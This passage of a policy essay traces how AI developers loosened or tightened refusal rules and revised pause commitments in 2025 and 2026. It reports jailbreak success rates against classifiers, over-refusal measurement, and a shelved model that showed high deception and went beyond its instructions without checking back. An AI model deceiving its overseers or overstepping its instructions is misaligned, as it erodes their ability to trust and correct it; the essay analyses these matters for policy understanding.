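| February 2025 | OpenAI rewrites the Model Spec around intellectual freedom | Written policy | Looser |
| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI weapons | Written policy | Looser |
| March 2025 | OpenAI allows images of public figures | Written policy and filters | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds filters against help with biological and similar weapons | Classifiers | Tighter |
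| August 2025 | OpenAI trains GPT-5 to give partial answers | Written policy and training | Both |
| 2025 | Anthropic narrows its political restrictions and adds cyber rules | Account rules | Both |
| October 2025 | OpenAI announces erotica for adults, then shelves it | None | No change |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 | Written policy | Tighter |
| August 2026 | OpenAI offers approved security workers two levels of access | Account rules | Looser for approved users |
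| October 2026 | OpenAI announces limits on weapons answers for teenagers | Model behaviour | Tighter |
| November 2026 | OpenAI suspends users who seek child abuse material | Account rules | Tighter |

### From refusing topics to withholding details

In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI aimed to list every reason for its models to refuse a request, so refusing for any other reason became an error. This was a bigger change than relaxing one rule, because the default in unclear cases shifted from refusing to answering.

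OpenAI gave examples of which requests its models should answer. A user who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders may lawfully trade shares. Someone planning a tobacco company should get a business plan without a lecture on ethics. The model should also calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for a user who shows no intention of building one, but refuse the same calculation to a user who says he wants to buy enough explosives. Refusing everyone would do little to protect people, because the formula is in school textbooks.

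OpenAI applied the same approach to pictures in March 2025, when it released image generation in GPT-4o and began to allow images of adult public figures, who could opt out, and of hateful symbols in educational or neutral contexts. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, described this as a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm. OpenAI still filtered both requests and finished images. This change carries more risk than the one on political discussion, because a convincing picture of a politician can mislead people in ways a summary of his views cannot.

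OpenAI changed how it trained models to refuse with GPT-5, in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to either answer a request fully or decline it, depending on whether they judged it acceptable, so small differences in wording mattered too much. Yuan and colleagues show two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one phrased as an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". GPT-5 withheld the figures even for the engineering version, but pointed the user to safety standards and offered to help with a checklist for suppliers.

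OpenAI calls such partial answers safe-completions. During training, graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. In an invented example, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to prefer the overview. Under the older method, OpenAI rewarded correct refusals themselves.

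The company also relaxed the underlying policy. Previously, a model had to refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Now it should refuse if the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Asked about the tactics of car thieves, a model now gives a broad overview of well-known methods, where it might once have refused. It should still refuse to give even general information to a user who states a clear intention to cause harm.

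OpenAI added the new style of refusal to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, about a month after GPT-5 came out. The company says it usually updates the Spec slightly before its models, but in this case the models changed first.

### Telling a repair from a lost protection

A fall in refusals can mean that a developer has reduced over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It can also mean that the model now helps people do harm. To tell the difference, testers need to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious, and how often it answers harmful requests in ways that break the rules. If the first rate falls while the second stays level, the developer has reduced over-refusal. If the second rate rises, users have lost some protection.

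In a test published in February 2025, Anthropic compared versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without its classifiers. It sent each version 10,000 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into breaking its rules. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. In a sample of ordinary conversations, the version with classifiers refused 0.38 percentage points more often, a difference too small to be statistically significant. That version also used 23.7% more computing power.

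Even with these rates, the classifiers could turn away far more harmless requests than the attacks they stop, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak (an invented figure), then among a million requests the classifiers would stop about 82 attacks that would otherwise have worked. If the 0.38-point difference is real, they would also turn away about 3,800 harmless requests, or 47 for every attack stopped. DJI had the same problem with its unlock applications. Turning away that many harmless requests may still be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a rude joke.

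The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 covers a wider range of requests. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, some harmless, some malicious and some ambiguous. The table gives their verdicts and those from a controlled experiment in which OpenAI trained two otherwise similar models, one by the old method and one by the new.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | Old method | New method |
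|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 85% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's answer | 32% | 56% | 30% | 53% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. In a separate test with automated graders, GPT-5's answers to malicious requests were safe 10 percentage points more often than o3's, and its answers to harmless requests were more helpful. Together, these results suggest OpenAI made GPT-5 more useful without reducing protection overall.

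The automated graders counted an answer as safe if it complied with OpenAI's content policy, which the company had just relaxed, so some answers could have become "safe" without becoming any less dangerous. The human reviews are more convincing, because the reviewers did not see the policy and still judged GPT-5 safer. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. In the controlled experiment, where only the safety training differed, the new method produced slightly more violations on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra violations were probably minor.

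Counting failures also doesn't show how harmful they are. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Severity matters more than the overall count if one detailed answer could help someone start an epidemic.

The evidence from outside OpenAI mainly covers harmless requests. Dai and colleagues found a drop in refusals with Wikipedia text, which is consistent with developers fixing unnecessary refusals, but it can't rule out that safeguards against harmful requests also weakened.

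A better filter can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that flags child sexual abuse images for human reviewers. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). If an older tool had flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find all 100. DJI never found a comparable way to reduce its applications.

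### Erotica for adults

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults from December. He wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many other users (404 Media, *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*). He also presented the move as following a principle, to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

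The announcement did not change any of the four layers. In the Model Spec it published two weeks later, OpenAI kept the rule against erotica and said only that it was exploring how to allow it in age-appropriate settings. OpenAI then delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it was concentrating on other products, according to TechSpot, and that it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

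OpenAI had commercial reasons to allow erotica. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, quotes an expert on dating chatbots who said that subscriptions earned little and that erotica would bring "quick money". xAI's chatbot, Grok, already had a "Spicy" mode, but a permissive rival was not enough to make OpenAI follow. Some of OpenAI's own investors opposed the plan. In the invented example of two companies, dropping a safeguard stops paying once it does enough harm to the company's own earnings, and the investors may have made a similar judgement about a scandal involving minors.

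### Changes at Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI

Anthropic's loosening mostly concerned politics. In 2025 it replaced a broad ban on political content with narrower bans on deception, on disrupting democratic processes and on targeting voters. According to Neowin, users had complained that the old rules got in the way of legitimate research and writing. In the same update Anthropic tightened its rules on cyberattacks. It also rewrote its section on police use but said this did not change what it allowed.

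Meta reported one of the clearest reductions in refusals when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It said the model declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. This change probably corrected needless refusals, since explaining both sides of a dispute seldom hurts anyone. But Meta's figure doesn't cover harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the model also became easier to misuse.

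In Google's own safety tests that spring, its Gemini 2.5 Flash model did worse than the previous version, by 4.1% when responding to text and 9.6% when responding to images. Google attributed part of the decline to false alarms by its graders. But the new model also followed instructions more faithfully, and Google acknowledged that the model sometimes produced prohibited content when users explicitly asked for it. Google hadn't announced any looser rule, so this looks like a side effect of training for helpfulness.

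xAI differs from the others because it sold Grok as less restricted from the beginning. It had fewer refusals to remove, and its main importance here is as a rival that shows what a permissive product can offer. Its looser limits also had costs, including an image tool that people used to undress strangers in photographs.

### Military customers

Rules on military work govern who may use a model and for what, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to permit national security work such as cybersecurity, which the old wording seemed to exclude.

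In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta can't suspend their accounts and depends on its licence terms. Researchers linked to China's army had already adapted an older Llama model despite the ban. The ban had therefore mainly restrained people who respected licences, much as DJI's block mainly restrained owners who hadn't tampered with their drones.

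Google gave up the most explicit promise, a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. In February 2025 it replaced the pledge with more general commitments to human oversight and international law. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika justified the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

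None of these changes corrected an over-refusal in the ordinary sense, although OpenAI's old wording also ruled out some defensive work. The harm Google had promised to avoid was still possible, and declining to build weapons is clearly a form of restraint. The companies also stood to make money, and in mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts are better evidence of commercial pressure than anything in the record on political topics. But Google's leaders may also have believed their argument about democracies, and many people who worry about AI weapons would still prefer democratic governments to have the best ones.

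A company that keeps such a limit may lose the work. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude because Anthropic refused to permit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

### Where the rules became stricter

The largest series of tighter safeguards concerned young and vulnerable people. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 to recognise signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct users to crisis services. Later that month it extended its rules on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to engage in sexual or violent role-play with them or help them hide dangerous behaviour.

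On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give users it classifies as teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that this applies even when a question "appears harmless". After two years of reducing refusals of harmless questions, OpenAI chose in this case to refuse more of them. It accepts that a teenager asking how a lock works for a school project will get a slightly less useful answer, in order to give less help to the rare user who is planning an attack.

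The same announcement included limits for all users on reconstructing past mass attacks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI can also end chats that fixate on violence. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell whether enforcement rose (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). We also can't tell how many of the referrals were justified.

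OpenAI's model already had to refuse requests for material that sexualises children. In November, the company added warning screens and a 24-hour suspension for users who make such requests. People who keep trying can lose their accounts permanently.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a would-be attacker. This kind of tightening is a response to the models' progress, since refusals that protected little when models knew less chemistry matter more as they learn more.

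Cybersecurity is harder, because a defender looking for a flaw asks much the same questions as an attacker. Developers increasingly respond by checking who is asking. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 includes a Cyber Verification Program for research that could serve attack or defense, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies. Approved users get fewer refusals, while the stricter rules still apply to everyone else. This resembles DJI's unlock system and could run into the same trouble if the number of applicants grows faster than the staff who review them.

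Such checks do little if an approved customer then gives others access. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before they let others use its models directly, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Apps that only use a model for their own features do not need approval.

Most of Anthropic's changes that autumn were clarifications. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered existing bans on fake accounts and invented news sites into one section and added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own.

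### Why developers loosened their rules

User complaints are the best-documented reason developers have loosened refusals. OpenAI says many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode" after it published the first Model Spec. It also says a March 2026 update, which reduced needless caveats and dead ends in GPT-5.3 Instant, directly reflected user feedback. Complaints create commercial pressure because annoyed users can cancel their subscriptions, but answering harmless questions doesn't require a company to give up any useful caution.

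The stated principle of intellectual freedom is harder to test as an explanation because it supports the same changes customers wanted. It does explain some details that customer demand alone does not. For example, OpenAI bars its models from tailoring political persuasion to a particular person or group, which campaigns would presumably pay for, but lets users ask for a general speech in favour of a candidate. However, a company committed only to the principle would have had little reason to wait until 2025 to adopt it.

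The February 2025 revision may have been a response to political pressure. It came about three weeks after Donald Trump took office, and his allies had accused AI companies of censoring conservatives. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration and said it had long believed in giving users more control. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, which gave developers that sell to the government a reason not to undo such changes.

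There is some evidence that competition influenced these changes. When Meta announced Llama 4, it compared the model's political slant with that of Grok, the most permissive competitor. But no developer has published figures for customers lost because of refusals, and OpenAI's retreat on erotica shows that developers don't always follow a rival's example.

The tightening is easier to explain by the risk of blame. OpenAI became stricter with minors and users in distress while it faced accusations that ChatGPT had led teenagers and adults to harm themselves. An unnecessary refusal annoys one user, who may complain or leave, whereas a harmful answer to a child can lead to a lawsuit. Developers have therefore had good reason to loosen their rules where refusals were mostly a nuisance and to tighten them where an answer could be traced to an injury. They have less reason to guard against harms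 that are hard to trace to a particular conversation, such as a gradual loss of trust in pictures of public figures.

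## Promises to pause or hold back AI models, and how competition changed them

Refusal rules cover what a finished model does for its users. AI developers have also promised to delay building or releasing a model if they can't make it safe enough. These promises can be much harder to keep, because a company that holds back its newest model still has to compete with its rivals' releases.

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its precautions were inadequate for its models, and it did not accept other companies' carelessness as an excuse. Since February 2026 its promise to delay has depended on how far ahead of its rivals it is and how careful they are.

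### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework combines a capability threshold, a test, a precaution, and a promise about what the company will do if the precaution isn't ready. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic's tests could not show that a model was well below the threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

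A model past that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) precautions. Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that most attackers could not steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the precautions weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, such as blocking certain answers. If those fell short, it promised to replace the model with a weaker one, or to delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

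The tests have to trigger before a model becomes dangerous, so the first version of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) included a safety margin. The margin was based on effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. A model that just missed triggering one test would have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, so Anthropic would catch it before it reached the dangerous level. The company dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict the right size, a measurement problem with no obvious link to competition.

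OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. Eleven companies besides Anthropic have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

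### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its policy. It had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic said in a footnote to the 2023 policy that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. Anthropic would then loosen its rules only after consulting governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

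By May 2025 another footnote had nearly reversed this position. It allowed that Anthropic might lower its precautions if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise about finances no longer appeared among the policy's governance commitments. The exception was therefore at least nine months old when the 2026 revision brought it wide attention.

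Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, moved the condition into the main design. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table compares what Anthropic promised to do if its precautions were not ready.

| Situation | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
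|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause | Pause | Delay until the precautions are ready or the lead is gone |
| Rivals are close, and all have strong precautions | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, but possibly lower the required precautions | No promise to delay |

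The last row matters most because it describes a close race. To be in the first row, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which is hard to get when companies keep their unreleased models secret. Even then, the promise would last only until rivals caught up. If Anthropic stopped with a six-month lead, that would take about six months, and it could then resume whether or not the precautions were ready.

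In the revision, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop if it could not build the next precautions, but it kept the ones it had already built. It still promised that, whatever its rivals did, its protections against its models helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons would stay at least as strong as they were.

Anthropic also added a requirement to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to a danger rivals have already created, the company must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must then approve the report. These requirements make a bad decision more embarrassing, but a company can still go ahead if it is willing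 to publish its reasons.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Competition was only one of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gave in the post announcing the revision. Another was that its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but unclear results persuaded hardly anyone.

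The US government had also become less interested in AI safety rules, and one company might be unable to take some of the precautions for future models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had reported that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

The company could have defined the future precautions so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected that option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for this, since few outsiders would have noticed.

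But the revision guarded against a problem that Anthropic had not yet met. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that no developer had paused and watched less careful rivals pull ahead. The precautions it had needed so far, ASL-3, had come at what it called reasonable cost. The timing is also uncomfortable, because two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, which was another of the old thresholds. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic had the required security and could make a convincing safety argument.

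This is fairly good evidence of commercial pressure. The harm was still possible, and Anthropic says the old policy had pushed it to build better filters. The evidence lacks an outside estimate of what a pause would have cost.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July. In April, after readers questioned the wording, the company clarified that it could still pause even where the policy did not require it. The July version says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, a promise it can keep without pausing.

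Other changes tightened the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But from July, Anthropic can limit the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it.

The July version also narrowed the definition of a highly capable model. Suppose AI progress normally runs at 10 units a year, and later AI tools contribute 6 of those units while everything else contributes only 4. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without the AI tools, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the total is still 10. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace doesn't qualify. However, the promises to delay apply only beyond this threshold, so the narrower definition also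 postpones the day when Anthropic might have to keep them.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it added a clause that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

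OpenAI's conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when that risk is already high. It is also easy to be more protective than the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 text because OpenAI has to keep its safeguards even if nobody can tell what rivals are doing. Its requirements stand until it has confirmed that a rival's release changed the situation, whereas Anthropic's main promise to delay applies only once Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead.

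The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected instead that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. That may be the bigger gap, since a company that can declare almost any safeguard sufficient has little need for an exception based on what rivals do.

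Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, and it did not list specific conditions as OpenAI had. But the two companies diverged on persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI's April revision left the risk of mass persuasion to policies outside its framework, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

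### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI restricted its work with a coming model, Astra, without waiting for its rivals to act. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had rated a model Critical.

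OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research.

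The pause shows that a leading developer can stop briefly without abandoning the race, but it is weaker evidence about a long pause. OpenAI was also reacting to a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, so it had just seen what could go wrong. And a model that can break into computer systems threatens the company training it. Chemical firms had a similar reason to prevent explosions in their own plants.

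OpenAI had to work out much of its response as it went along. It had said in the 2025 blog post that it did not yet know what it would do about Critical capabilities, and in August 2026 it was still defining the security rules while the work was on hold. It promised to revise the framework. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, and said it was writing rules to require this. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra that month, and by November it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

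### Grading the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had agreed to eight commitments the White House negotiated in 2023. These included testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that a company had met them.

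OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing, since describing its defences could help a thief. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Disclosure is still worth measuring, because a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure a rival or a regulator.

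The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades a wider range of behaviour. The institute collects public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to give each company a letter grade. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The grades reflect what the panel thinks a responsible company should do, so a company that keeps every promise can still get a C because it promised too little. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and some readers will think its standards too strict.

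The difference between a C and a C+ is too small to be much evidence of which company is safer. An average can also hide a complete failure on the most important promise, since a company that scored 90% on seven commitments and zero on the eighth would still average 79%. None of the eight White House commitments concerned pausing, and no grade can show whether a company would stop training a valuable model, because it has not yet faced that decision.

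A company can also improve its score for keeping promises by promising less. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported, among other lapses, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It explained that rushing tests made them worse, which is reasonable, and the delay was trivial. But the same delay would not have been a lapse under the new rule. Anyone who scores compliance should also record how the promises have changed.

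### Is a conditional promise worth anything?

The best argument for Anthropic's revision is that a developer that pauses alone could make things worse. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful developer also loses access to the most advanced models, which it needs for safety research, and much of its influence over new laws. It would earn less than its rivals, as in the invented example of two companies. If Gan's model is right, its restraint would also achieve little.

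This argument depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, and every company has an incentive to believe that about itself. It also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. Anthropic's original policy was a bet that it would. The company says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, though rivals may be more willing to copy a document than a costly pause.

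Its defenders can also say that a promise means little if everyone expects the company to break it. If the required security might take years to build and rivals are months behind, an unconditional promise to pause amounts to a promise to leave the business. A company that admits in advance that it might not pause is more honest than one that promises to pause and later finds an excuse not to.

However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because it had promised to pause cannot get those years back. Anthropic had always said that it would update the policy, but in 2023 it expected most updates to be incremental.

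Critics also reply that a promise conditional on rivals binds no one. Suppose three companies each promise to keep a precaution as long as the other two do. If all three drop it, none has broken its word, since each can point to the others. The promises alone therefore can't bring about the safer outcome.

That reply is a little overstated. In the kind of race *Racing to Ruin* describes, a believable conditional promise can persuade rivals to stop, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors could work this way. But the commitment depends on strong evidence that all of them are careful, and the studies of compliance suggest that outsiders seldom have such evidence.

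A condition also binds a company more if someone else decides whether it has been met. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to consult governments before loosening its rules in an emergency. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. A neutral body with access to every developer's unreleased models could judge this better, but it would need the companies' cooperation.

### Agreeing to slow down together

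If a company would lose too much by pausing alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to pause together. OpenAI moved towards this in the autumn of 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that developers needed shared standards for when to slow or stop. He wanted work on industry standards to begin with or without government support, though he also wrote that the situation "demands more than voluntary commitments".

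*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities and raise those limits as confidence in safety grew. At each limit, they would first have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

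Such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products looks like such an agreement. A good motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, and companies may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore take much less legal risk by jointly asking Congress to order a pause than by agreeing on one themselves.

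Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of work. Companies can probably share methods for monitoring their models without much legal risk, but an agreement on when to stop training is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

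On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Public statements seem weak evidence of an agreement, because executives who see the same dangers can reach the same view separately. But even a weak lawsuit costs money to fight, and it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage public statements that might show rivals that they would all prefer to slow down.

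Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Companies could use an exemption as cover for agreements unrelated to safety, such as keeping prices up or new competitors out. Guidance would carry less of that risk and could reassure companies that want to share test results. But it would mainly clarify when the government would sue, and it would not stop private customers, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

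## Voluntary safeguards that have lasted under pressure

Some voluntary safeguards have lasted for many years. Adobe's Photoshop has refused to open scans of many banknotes since 2003, and DNA manufacturers have screened orders under a shared protocol since 2009. One of the clearest cases of an AI developer holding back a product was much briefer, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

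These cases count against the view that voluntary limits always erode, but only if the company gave something up to keep the limit and no law or official was making it do so.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to the Associated Press (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI could not simply train the model to be less persistent.

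OpenAI cancelled the release at a bad time for business, the day before its annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, though nobody has published figures for how many did.

Other circumstances reduced the cost of shelving the model. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it planned to build later versions on the shelved model's base, so it did not lose most of its investment. It was also short of computing power, so it lost less by delaying a product that would bring in more customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that earlier that month the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

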